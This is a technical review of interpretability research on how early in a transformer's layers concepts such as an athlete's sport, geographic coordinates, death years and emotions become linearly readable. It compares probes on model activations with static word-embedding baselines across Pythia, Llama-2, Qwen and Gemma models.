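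Without the matrix M, applying the unembedding at the name would probably not reveal the sport. Geva and colleagues looked at cases in GPT-2 where an attention head had extracted the right answer from the subject. The answer ranked first in the head's output, but only about 1,000th on average when they applied the unembedding to the subject's activation. The model stores the attribute at the name along a direction that doesn't match the unembedding well, and the head maps it to one that does.

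The Google DeepMind team then applied the same weights to earlier layers, subtracting each layer's own average. Accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and mostly levelled off around layer 8. Random guessing among three sports would score 33%, and always naming the most common sport would score somewhat more if the groups were unequal. The weights come from layer 16, so this also shows that the model represents the sport along much the same direction from layer 6 to layer 16, which the additive structure of the residual stream does not guarantee by itself.

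MLPs in layers 8, 11 and 13 still contributed strongly to the correct sport's score, although accuracy hardly rose there. The team attributes this to these layers amplifying a signal that earlier layers have already written. That would widen the gap between the sports without moving many more athletes to the correct side of the boundary.

### From name tokens to a sport

The golf example might have caused the model to look up each athlete's sport when it otherwise wouldn't have. To check, the team gave Pythia only an athlete's name, preceded by the start-of-text marker. The probe's accuracy fell a little but stayed fairly high. The model apparently looks up the sport whenever it processes a familiar athlete's name. An early probe at "Jordan" therefore detects a fact about the athlete, which becomes an output concept only if the rest of the prompt makes the sport the answer.

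Next, the team replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average, which reduced accuracy only slightly. Doing the same to the attention in layer 0 or layer 1 made accuracy collapse. So the first two layers combine the name's tokens, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup without further attention.

| What the probe reads | Position in the network | Accuracy |
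|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, unmodified model | Layer 16 | 98% |
| Full prompt, unmodified model | Layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name only, averaged attention from layer 2 on | After layer 15 | 94% |
| Name only, averaged attention from layer 2 on | After layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with the layer 1 MLP also averaged | After layer 15 | 90% |
| The same, with the layer 1 MLP also averaged | After layer 6 | 81% |

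The last two rows matter because they make it possible to say what enters layer 2. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in a layer both read the same stream, so the layer 0 MLP sees only the token's own embedding. It works as a second embedding table. Without the layer 1 MLP, the first two layers do nothing except embed the tokens and move the results to the end of the name. For names of two tokens, the team also fixed the attention weights at their averages, with little further loss. The stream entering layer 2 is then exactly

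f(first name) + g(last name) + constant.

This is the situation in the four-name example, where no linear probe could find the sport. Any weighted sum s of such an activation must satisfy

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan).

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If a probe puts both above its threshold, it must also put at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan above it, whatever sport they play. This is why a probe reads the sport poorly after layer 1, even though the stream already contains the whole name. The embedding of a distinctive surname often still carries some information about the sport. The same problem arises for places and historical figures, since Pythia splits 97% of those names tested in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) into several tokens.

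Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found a similar division of labour between attention and MLPs for ordinary words. They took single-token words, such as "poor", and fed them to a model in two pieces, "po" and "or". They measured how closely a late activation at the second piece matched the one for the intact word. The match was close for some splits but not for others, such as "err" and "or" for "error".

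Copying one component's output at a time from a successful split into a failed one showed that Llama 2 7B combines the pieces in layer 1, the second of its 32 layers. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the layer 1 attention output closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. When they shared their first piece, copying that output made almost no difference, but copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Attention thus brings over the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

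Words split into more tokens needed more layers. Copying the whole stream at the last token closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The number of layers also depended on how the model encodes token positions. Among the twelve models tested, those with rotary encodings, the kind Pythia uses, needed one to five layers, while those with a learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2, needed five to ten. A name's category may therefore become readable later in GPT-2 than in Pythia simply because GPT-2 combines the name's tokens later.

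However, the method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, which most full names lack. Recovering the usual vector for "poor" is also easier than recalling a person's occupation.

### Trained probes, and how far to trust the 90%

A probe with weights from layer 16 could miss a sport that the model encodes along a different direction in layer 3. In their third post, the Google DeepMind team therefore also trained logistic regression probes on each layer, using 80% of the two-token names for training and the other 20% for testing, with ten random splits per layer. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly through layers 2 to 6, with a marked jump between layers 4 and 5. The sport does become easier to read in these layers, even when the probes are fitted to each layer separately.

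The team also used the trained probe to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They replaced only the part of the activation that lies in the probe's directions with the corresponding part from another prompt, and this changed the model's output. Other researchers had shown that such swaps can mislead by activating pathways that are normally dormant. The team argues that this problem mainly affects directions chosen for their effect on the output, whereas their probe was trained only to predict labels.

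Overfitting is less of a concern here than in many probing studies because the team tested the trained probe on held-out names. With 300 or fewer test names, however, an accuracy of 90% has a sampling error of at least 1.7 percentage points. The weight-derived probe has no training set to overfit, although the team chose L16H20 for its effect on these same athletes.

The filter is a more serious problem. The team points out that if Pythia guessed a sport at random for each of 1,000 athletes, about 333 would pass a filter for correct answers. Requiring more than 50% probability removes most uncertain guesses, but not confident ones based on a cue such as a Spanish surname, which a probe could also use. Such cues may well account for a few points of accuracy, but they can't explain most of the result, because a linear probe could already use them after layer 1, where the sport is poorly readable.

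The 90% also applies only to a choice among three sports. Almost any attribute that differs between the sports, such as the league, would be enough to make that choice. Picking one sport out of thirty or identifying an athlete's team would be a harder test, and the same layers might not pass it.

### The search for the lookup in individual neurons

The team narrowed the lookup to five MLPs, then tried to explain how the neurons in those MLPs turn a pair of names into a sport. The simplified network was right 86% of the time for two-token names. The team says it mostly failed to explain how the network does this, though it ruled out some simple possibilities.

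The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each detect particular pairs of names and write everything the model knows about those people. In that case the five MLPs would work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did significant damage, especially the connections from layer 2. Under this hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, so the team found nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan and removed neurons one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. Only his draft year and the year of an Olympic Games showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both are years.

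A third test measured where the model combines the first and last names. It took a neuron's activation for Michael Jordan, subtracted its average for other people called Jordan and its average for other people called Michael, and added its average for names with neither. The result is zero if the neuron just adds a contribution from each name, and positive if it responds to the combination. Among neurons that directly affect what L16H20 reads, typically about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron itself and the rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining.

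The second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs hash each full name, turning it into an arbitrary vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token. Later MLPs would then map these vectors to sports. The hashed vectors of two basketball players would have nothing in common, so a probe should do no better than chance on new athletes in the hashing layers and improve sharply afterwards. The smooth rise in accuracy contradicts this prediction. Familiar names also produced larger MLP writes than unfamiliar ones, although pure hashing would treat them alike.

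A weaker version of the claim may still be right. The team measured how far each MLP's output departs from the additive rule for Jordan and Duncan, on a scale where 0% follows the rule exactly and 100% breaks it completely. Most MLPs scored 60–70%, while the residual stream rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

One neuron with an obvious role was neuron 6045 in layer 5, which was more active for baseball players than for the others (AUROC 0.89) and accounts for part of the jump in probe accuracy between layers 4 and 5. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies baseball information already in the stream, but removing the directions associated with this lowered its AUROC only to about 0.83. On ordinary text, it also responded to unrelated things, including the word "External" in "External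 Links".

None of this weakens the evidence that the sport is readable by layer 6. But the lookup is spread over several layers, so the sport doesn't appear at a single layer, and the earliest layer at which it can be read depends on the accuracy required.

### Are early layers limited to nearby text?

The sport lookup needs only the name, and adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" hardly changed the early activations, so the Google DeepMind team asked whether early layers in general process only the last few tokens. Their fifth post describes a test on arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They ran each passage in full, then ran only its last five or ten tokens. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation from both runs' last-token activations and measured the cosine similarity between the results.

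With five tokens of context, the two activations were much more alike in early layers than in later ones. The similarity declined gradually from layer 0 to layer 10 and then roughly levelled off. Cutting the text to a single token gave much lower similarity even after layer 0, so early layers draw on the preceding few tokens as well as the current token's embedding.

Even with ten tokens, though, the similarity was usually well below 1, so some information from further back arrives early. The team calls this a soft specialisation. The main exceptions were punctuation marks and common words such as "of" and "the", whose activations already depended on distant text in the first layer. This is possibly because these tokens don't need to be combined with others to form a word, so the model can use them for other purposes immediately. Activations at commas, for instance, sometimes hold a summary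 of the preceding clause. Pieces of longer words were the least sensitive to distant text.

A concept that depends on text several sentences earlier is therefore less likely than an athlete's sport to be readable in the first few layers. The test doesn't establish this for any particular concept, because even a small change in an activation can carry the relevant information.

### Other entities and other models

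Geva and colleagues first described an early lookup at the name, which they called subject enrichment. At layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J, for example, the top-scoring vocabulary tokens for the quarterback Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In later layers, nearly half of a subject's 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, and for the best single token's embedding it was 19.3% and 28.6%.

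To find the source of the increase, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive sublayers at the last subject token and measured the effect at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2. Zeroing early MLPs cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. This agrees with the athlete study on where the knowledge comes from. It is weaker evidence of when the knowledge becomes readable, because the measure relies on the model's output readout, which works badly in early layers.

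They also gave later attention sublayers the subject's activations from an earlier layer, between the embeddings and layer 20. The share of cases in which attention extracted the right answer fell by up to half, so later heads depend on the enrichment and not on the name alone.

MLPs may matter less in some architectures. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, the early attention sublayers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the last subject token. If attention in these models does more than collect the name's tokens, the clear split between gathering by attention and lookup by MLPs may be specific to models like Pythia and GPT-2. The category could still become readable at a similar depth in both groups of models.

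*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined how Pythia 2.8B turns such early knowledge into an answer. It used the same construction, a head's matrix combined with the unembedding, to see what individual heads extract from a name. Head L22H17 extracts basketball but no other sport, and the sport heads extract nothing for Stephen Hawking. Some heads extract the sport even when the prompt asks for something else, so they boost "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This is good evidence that the model stores the sport at the name regardless of the question.

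Other heads attend to the question and raise the scores of many sports, whichever athlete the prompt names. The MLPs at the last token do much the same. The right answer scores highest because both the athlete and the question raise its score. A readout at the last token can therefore show "basketball" among its top words partly because the question is about sports. Knowledge of the athlete shows up in the differences between the sports' scores.

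*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of circuit in two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It repeated part of the athlete study's analysis with basketball players, films, cities and songs. Early heads again merged the name into its last token, and later heads moved attributes from there to the end of the prompt.

They mainly studied whether activations distinguish entities known to the model from unknown ones. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of learned directions, and looked for directions active on only one of the two groups. In the 2B model, the best directions separated the groups increasingly well up to about layer 9 of 26, then levelled off. That is about a third of the way through, later than the 90% mark for sports in Pythia. The difference may come from the model or the method. A trained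 probe can combine many directions, so it could well succeed earlier than any single one.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name the activation at its last token retains. They fed this activation back into the model at the embedding level and trained one extra vector per layer to prompt the model to write out the full name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and activations from the middle layers worked best. With random three-token sequences instead of names, the best result in Phi-2 was 9%, so the model represents names as units rather than just storing recent tokens. A name's frequency in a large text corpus mattered more than its number of tokens.

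This decoder is far from linear, because the model itself reconstructs the name. But Morand and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the activation for a landmark to the activation for its country, using just 50 examples. With the mapped activations, Phi-2 wrote the right country for new landmarks 74% of the time. Averaging the activations of all the name's tokens made the name easier to reconstruct but the country harder to recover with a linear map.

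### Neurons that respond to one entity

The athlete study found no neuron dedicated to a single person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons dedicated to single entities, using 200 popular ones that included countries, cities, films and famous people. For each entity, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the MLP neuron whose activation at the end of the name was strongest and most consistent across the prompts. They searched every layer, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28.

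The neuron for Barack Obama is in layer 2. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, reversing the activation damaged recall of the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model in general.

Yona and colleagues then tried the opposite by replacing a name in a question with the letter X, giving X the average activation for an entity, and setting one neuron to the value it takes for, say, Obama. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer when it had the name, the right answer was among its top five next tokens. With no neuron set, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. The 63.3% is probably optimistic because they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, from a range of up to 200 times the normal difference.

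The evidence from the six other models is weaker. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B comes closest, with the same neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities and 123 neurons passing the first test. Outside the Qwen family, only 33 to 40 neurons per model passed it, and the selected neurons were typically deeper in the network and spread over more layers. Setting an entity's five top-ranked neurons recovered knowledge for 23 of 37 entities in OLMo-7B and 12 of 33 in OpenLLaMA-7B, but for only 5 of 40 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, setting several neurons recovered knowledge for 75 of 131 entities, and setting the top neuron alone did so for 74.

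In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron that responds to a name usually also responds to misspellings of it, and the one for Paris also responds to the name in other scripts. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons represent the entity rather than a string of tokens. But in their list of neurons, Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. These neurons may respond largely to the last word of the name.

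A neuron for each entity would also not be enough to make a category readable. Suppose one neuron in layer 2 responds to Michael Jordan, another responds to Tim Duncan, and the two write unrelated vectors. A probe could learn that both vectors mean basketball, but it could classify players it had not seen in training only if their neurons, or later layers, wrote something that basketball players have in common. The neuron experiments show that Qwen2.5-7B can identify many famous entities within its first six layers, whereas the athlete study, which tested held-out names, shows that Pythia has written a shared "basketball" component by layer 6.

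## How much of an early probe's accuracy is already in the word embeddings?

The athlete study avoided labels that a single name token reveals. Many other labels are easier to guess from the words alone. The Portuguese words in "Rio Grande do Sul" suggest Brazil or Portugal, and "Nairobi" occurs so often near "Kenya" that its embedding could encode East Africa before the first layer runs. A probe that locates such places from layer 5 activations may be using information already present at layer 0.

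Even if a probe's accuracy comes entirely from the word embeddings, the concept is still linearly readable by the usual definition, because the embedding table is part of the model. But the result doesn't show that the early layers computed the concept. To check that, researchers need the probe's score at layer 0, and ideally also its score on word vectors from outside the model. Control tasks with random labels don't help, because they test whether the probe can memorize arbitrary pairings, and the association between "Nairobi" and Kenya is real.

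### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

The best-known probing results of this kind concern geography and history. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark trained ridge regression probes on Llama-2 and Pythia activations at the last token of each place name to predict the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places worldwide. They also probed for the locations of places within the United States and New York City, the death years of about 37,500 historical figures, and the dates of artworks and news headlines. They took the results as evidence of "coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world" rather than a large collection of superficial statistics.

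At 60% of the network's depth, the probes on Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.88 for world coordinates and 0.79 for year of death. The 70B model reached 0.91 and 0.84. Small MLP probes were barely more accurate than linear ones. Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

Asking the model for the location barely changed the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it noticeably. Embeddings don't depend on the preceding text, so the random tokens must have disturbed something the layers add.

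About a quarter of the place names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing a token that names the region. This makes the last token's embedding less informative, but attention in the first layer can still copy "Iowa" to the last token.

They also raised a serious objection to their own interpretation. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, all roughly at right angles, and represents each place only by its country's direction. A probe can then give each direction a weight equal to the country's average latitude, and so predict that average for every place in the country. The latitudes would come from the probe's training labels, and the model would encode only which country each place is in.

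Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This error is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing. In Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was missing from the training data. For historical figures whose century was missing, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes usually placed an unseen country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned some geography, and noted that features for regions larger than countries could produce the same pattern.

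### The same probes on fixed word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz applied the same method to static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz took two sets of these embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and fitted ridge regression probes using Gurnee and Tegmark's names and train-test split.

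For comparison, Barenholtz extracted activations from Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, which both have 32 layers, and chose the best layer for each on validation data. The Llama-2 probes scored within 0.01 of the published results. The table gives R² on 6,690 test places and 7,316 test figures.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
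| Word2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, last token | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0, average of all tokens | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 (layer 24) | 0.79 (layer 24) | 0.70 (layer 28) |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average of all tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
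| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 (layer 24) | 0.88 (layer 24) | 0.78 (layer 24) |

The averaged layer-0 embeddings reach between 60% and 76% of the R² at the selected layers. An R² of 0.5 for latitude at layer 5 would therefore not be evidence that the first five layers had done anything useful. But these ratios understate the later layers' contribution. In Llama-2-7B, the share of latitude variance left unexplained falls almost fourfold, from 47% at layer 0 to 12% at the selected layer.

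None of the selected layers is early. Barenholtz also saved activations from layers 4 and 8 but reports no scores for them, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement comes in the first third of the network. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves, which include both of these models, suggest that some of it does.

Static vectors can predict coordinates because word use varies with geography. In GloVe, the vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", presumably because Britain, India and Australia all lie east of the United States. Western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "mozambican" and "dengue". A place's similarity to a single such word can correlate with one of its coordinates at up to 0.45.

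Barenholtz then removed the directions spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors, which lowered R² for latitude by 0.095. Removing the directions spanned by matched sets of random words lowered it by 0.032. Country names therefore matter more than most words, but most of the signal remained without them, so it must be spread over many other kinds of words.

### Vectors for entities instead of words

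An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name, or a person and a city that share a name. To see how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. Its article vector for the Caspian Sea reflects how that sea is written about on Wikipedia, rather than how the words "Caspian" and "sea" are used in general. The next table covers only the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an article vector, and uses the transformers' selected layers.

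| Representation | Latitude / longitude R² | Median error | Year of death R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2's on year of death. For places, however, Pythia's median error is less than half that of the entity vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can lower it substantially even when many predictions are accurate. Pythia seems to get most places roughly right and some badly wrong, while the entity vectors' errors are more even.

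Barenholtz is clear that the comparison is unfair. The entity vectors already identify the place or person, whereas a transformer must work that out from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the datasets. And entities that have a vector are easier for every representation. Llama-2's R² for latitude, for example, is 0.89 on places with a vector and 0.70 on the rest. Barenholtz therefore treats the result as an existence proof that fixed associations can reproduce most of the probe's performance, given the right entity.

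The entity vectors are less direct evidence about the early layers than the layer-0 scores are. Pythia's embedding table has no entry for the Caspian Sea, so the model has to build an equivalent from the name's tokens. The athlete study suggests that the first few layers do this kind of work. If so, the entity vectors show what such a lookup could provide without further reasoning about space or time, but not that the information was available at layer 0.

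### Mostly the right country and the right century

Most of the variation in the coordinates is between countries. Guessing each place's position as the average of that country's training examples would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so knowing where places lie within their countries could add at most 0.04 and 0.03. For years of death, knowing the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00.

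A high R² can thus come entirely from sorting names into groups. Barenholtz checked this by correlating predictions with true values after subtracting each country's average from both. For latitude, the correlation was 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.35 for Llama-2. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was no higher than 0.12 for any representation. When Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama-2 probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences the probe predicted within countries were mostly error.

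Another analysis in the same paper is more favorable to the transformers. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. As expected, its R² for world coordinates was almost zero. But its correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2, and to 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia. The activations evidently contain more local geography than the original probe extracted. A probe for world coordinates improves most by getting countries right, and the weights that do this can put places within a country in the wrong order.

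Most of this local ordering can't be predicted linearly from these static vectors. Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, and the correlations in Llama-2 fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions left them at 0.54 and 0.52. But for historical figures, the weak ordering within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03, so the static vectors account for nearly all of it.

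These results also come from deep layers. Nobody has shown at which layer the local geography becomes readable. Local geography would be a better test of early computation than world coordinates, because so little of it is in the word vectors.

### Continents missing from the training data

Barenholtz made the earlier test, which left out countries, harder by leaving out whole continents. With a random split, the probe on layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.89 for both latitude and longitude. For places on a continent left out of training, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average of the true positions. Pythia and the static embeddings also failed.

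The errors were largest for longitude in the Americas and Oceania. With the Americas missing, the typical error for American places was about 142 degrees in Pythia and 153 in Llama-2, roughly the error from placing them all in the middle of the remaining continents.

Features for individual countries would explain this failure, since a probe's weight for a country can't be fitted if that country never appears in the training data. But a model with an accurate map could also fail this test if the map's axes are curved, because a straight line fitted to four continents would then miss the fifth. The experiment with missing countries left neighbouring countries in the training data, which may be why those probes still got the direction right.

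The transformers did somewhat better on time. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and predicted each from the other four. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors scored below zero. Llama-2's score was far below the 0.78 it reached with a random split. But a small advantage on held-out periods, where the static vectors fail completely, is better evidence of added structure than a large advantage on groups included in the training data.

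Barenholtz concludes only that accurate probes and success on new names can't establish that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them. Llama-2-7B was the largest model in the comparison, and larger ones may do better on unseen continents. The static baseline is probably too weak because averaging ignores word order. The comparison also provides no evidence about interventions.

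### Concepts that a whole passage expresses

A passage of text gives a static baseline many more words than a name does. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) reported a direction in 25 open-weight models that separates descriptions of pain from matched controls. Barenholtz repeated the test with averaged word vectors, which separated held-out sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Keyword counts had reached 0.73, and the language models 0.91 to 1.00, though the models' scores come from the best of many layers.

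The static vectors did much worse at distinguishing pain from intensely positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. The directions in the language models separated the two in every case. Words for strong feelings occur in both kinds of sentence, so telling the sentences apart depends more on how the words combine. This comparison therefore shows more about what the layers add than the original controls do.

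Barenholtz also tested stories that a language model had written about twelve emotions without naming them. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for a uniform guess. A story that can't use the word "desperate" can still mention the arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages that a desperate character is likely to face. Any study that relies on such a ban to show that a model represents an abstract emotion needs this word-vector baseline.

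The embeddings inside a model can do the same. Abdelwahab and colleagues probed the 32-layer Llama-3-8B for ambition in texts of one to three sentences. They had a language model write pairs of similar texts, one expressing ambition and one not, and discarded pairs that used words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". One positive example is about a character who aims "to reach a million followers this year".

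At layer 0, a probe on the last token was correct about 50% of the time, which is chance. The last token is usually a punctuation mark, which has the same vector in either kind of text. But a probe on the average of all the tokens' layer-0 embeddings reached 87%, which is higher than the last-token probe's 81% at layer 1 and close to its 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32.

Attention that merely averaged the embeddings of the preceding words could produce a larger jump than the one from 50% to 81%, so that jump doesn't show that the first layer computes something about ambition. The test texts may also be unusually easy to classify by averaging, because a single model wrote all of them from the same prompts. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns in the wording could reveal the label.

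They argue that averaging fails in longer contexts. They built 50 stories of 32 sentences in which only the 11th and 22nd sentences expressed ambition. With activations from layer 13, the score of a probe on the current word rose above its threshold during those two sentences and fell back afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not follow the changes, because the average dilutes each sentence. If all the sentences are equally long, the 11th makes up only one eleventh of the average when it ends.

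However, they showed this with averages of layer-13 activations, so the failure comes from averaging over a long text and is little evidence about embeddings in particular. Averaging layer-0 embeddings over just the current sentence might track ambition quite well, and would be a useful baseline for testing the claim that the model's own computation is necessary.

The results for democracy, another of the four concepts, show that the apparent gain from depth can also depend on the probe. With all 4,096 entries, the last-token probe scored 79% at layer 1 and 96% at layer 15. After compression to 80 principal components, it scored 88% at layer 1 and only 80% at layer 15. Each component is a weighted sum of the entries, so the full probe could in principle have matched the 88%. Its lower score at layer 1 must reflect how it was trained, and the true gain between the two layers is probably smaller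 than 17 points.

### Street maps and Othello boards

In small transformers trained from scratch on a single kind of sequence, the role of the embeddings depends on the concept. In networks trained on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston, small MLP probes could tell which square of a city grid a route had reached. They were 51 to 55 percentage points more accurate than the same probes on untrained networks. This advantage almost disappeared when the networks were trained on sequences with the tokens shuffled across the whole dataset.

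Most of this knowledge was in the embedding table. When the activations for one route were replaced with those for a second, the network continued as if it were at the second route's location, and about four fifths of that effect was already available at layer 0. Neighbouring junctions often appear in the same routes, so training gives them related embeddings, much as it does for "Nairobi" and "Kenya".

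In a network trained on Othello games, by contrast, the state of the board became readable gradually over the layers. Each token is a move, and the same move can occur on very different boards, so a move's fixed embedding can't encode the board. The network has to compute the board by combining the move with all the earlier ones.

These experiments tested the hypothesis that a network encodes only the features it needs to predict the next token. Predictions for two of the datasets were published before training, and at least one failed for each dataset. In mazes, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so late activations should not have encoded the starting cell. But a probe for the starting cell was 15 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, above the predicted maximum of 10. In web-server logs, a probe could recover a running count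 of large responses, even after a control for position in the sequence, although the hypothesis implied that the network would not encode this count.

The starting cell is one of the input tokens, so attention could have copied it forward. A concept can therefore become more readable at a given position above layer 0 even if the layers compute nothing new about it and it isn't obviously needed for the next prediction.

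### Where a rise above layer 0 comes from

The same kind of copying explains part of the rise in accuracy of the probes for place and time, since attention brings information from the rest of the name to its last token. A probe on the average embedding of all the name's tokens gives a rough estimate of how much this copying alone could contribute. For year of death in Pythia, averaging raises R² from 0.34 to 0.52, which is half of the full rise to 0.70. For latitude, it accounts for less than a tenth of the rise.

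Averages can't capture combinations of words, for the same reason that no linear probe could find the sport in the four-name example. For a numerical label such as latitude, this limit implies a minimum error. Suppose that each word in these names is one token:

| Place | Latitude |
|---|---|
| East London, a city in South Africa | 33° south |
| West London | 51° north |
| East Timor | 9° south |
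| West Timor | 10° south |

A linear probe on word embeddings must predict latitudes for East London and West Timor that add up to the same total as its predictions for West London and East Timor. The true latitudes add up to −43 degrees for the first pair and +42 for the second, so whatever weights the probe uses, its errors on the four places must total at least 85 degrees, an average of about 21 per place. If a probe at a later layer gets all four right, the model has treated at least some of these names as units.

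Across a whole dataset, a probe could beat the average of the token embeddings even if the model hasn't combined the tokens. An average gives every token the same weight and ignores word order, so a probe that read each token's embedding separately could score higher. For two-word names, the right baseline has one set of weights for the first word and another for the second. The stream entering layer 2 of the simplified Pythia in the athlete study has this form, so the improvement over the next few layers is good evidence of a lookup. The published probes for place and time have no equivalent comparison.

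The early layers may be adding information even if a probe's accuracy stays flat from layer 0 onwards. At layer 0, a probe might predict the right century for a historical figure from an old-fashioned first name. A few layers later, the activations may encode who the person is, and a probe might reach the same accuracy using facts about their life that the model learned in training. Testing the probes on people whose names suggest the wrong century would distinguish the two cases.

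## Which output concepts become readable only later?

An athlete's sport is readable early because the model needs little more than the name to look it up. Some output concepts take less work than this, and others take more. The word "terrible" suggests a bad review as soon as its embedding enters the residual stream, but the model can interpret "not terrible" only after attention has combined the two words. The model normally has to identify the country where an athlete was born before it can name that country's capital. Whether the model will solve a maths problem correctly may depend on every sentence of the prompt.

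Extra steps take extra layers because each sublayer can read only what earlier sublayers have written. In Pythia 2.8B, looking up an athlete's sport takes the MLPs in layers 2 to 6. If a second lookup started from that result and took as many layers, its answer wouldn't be ready before layer 11 of 32. The model would also need to store the second fact after layer 6, since the stream has already passed the earlier MLPs. Lookups that don't depend on each other can run in parallel at different positions, so comparing two athletes' sports adds only the layers needed for the comparison.

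This reasoning gives the earliest layer at which a concept could appear if the model takes every step. The concept can appear later than that, or earlier if the model has memorized the answer and skips a step.

### Sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and word relations

Most studies of concepts expressed by a whole passage find these concepts easiest to read in the middle of the network. The survey by Lee and colleagues reports that probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity work best in middle layers and get worse towards the end. In one 28-layer model, layer 15 was best for six concepts, including sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness.

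In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) got different results. They trained linear probes on every layer of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers), then looked for the "belief point", the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most in a single step. In Gemma, it was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity, and sentiment also consolidated late. In Llama, it was layer 14 for toxicity but layer 1 for truthfulness.

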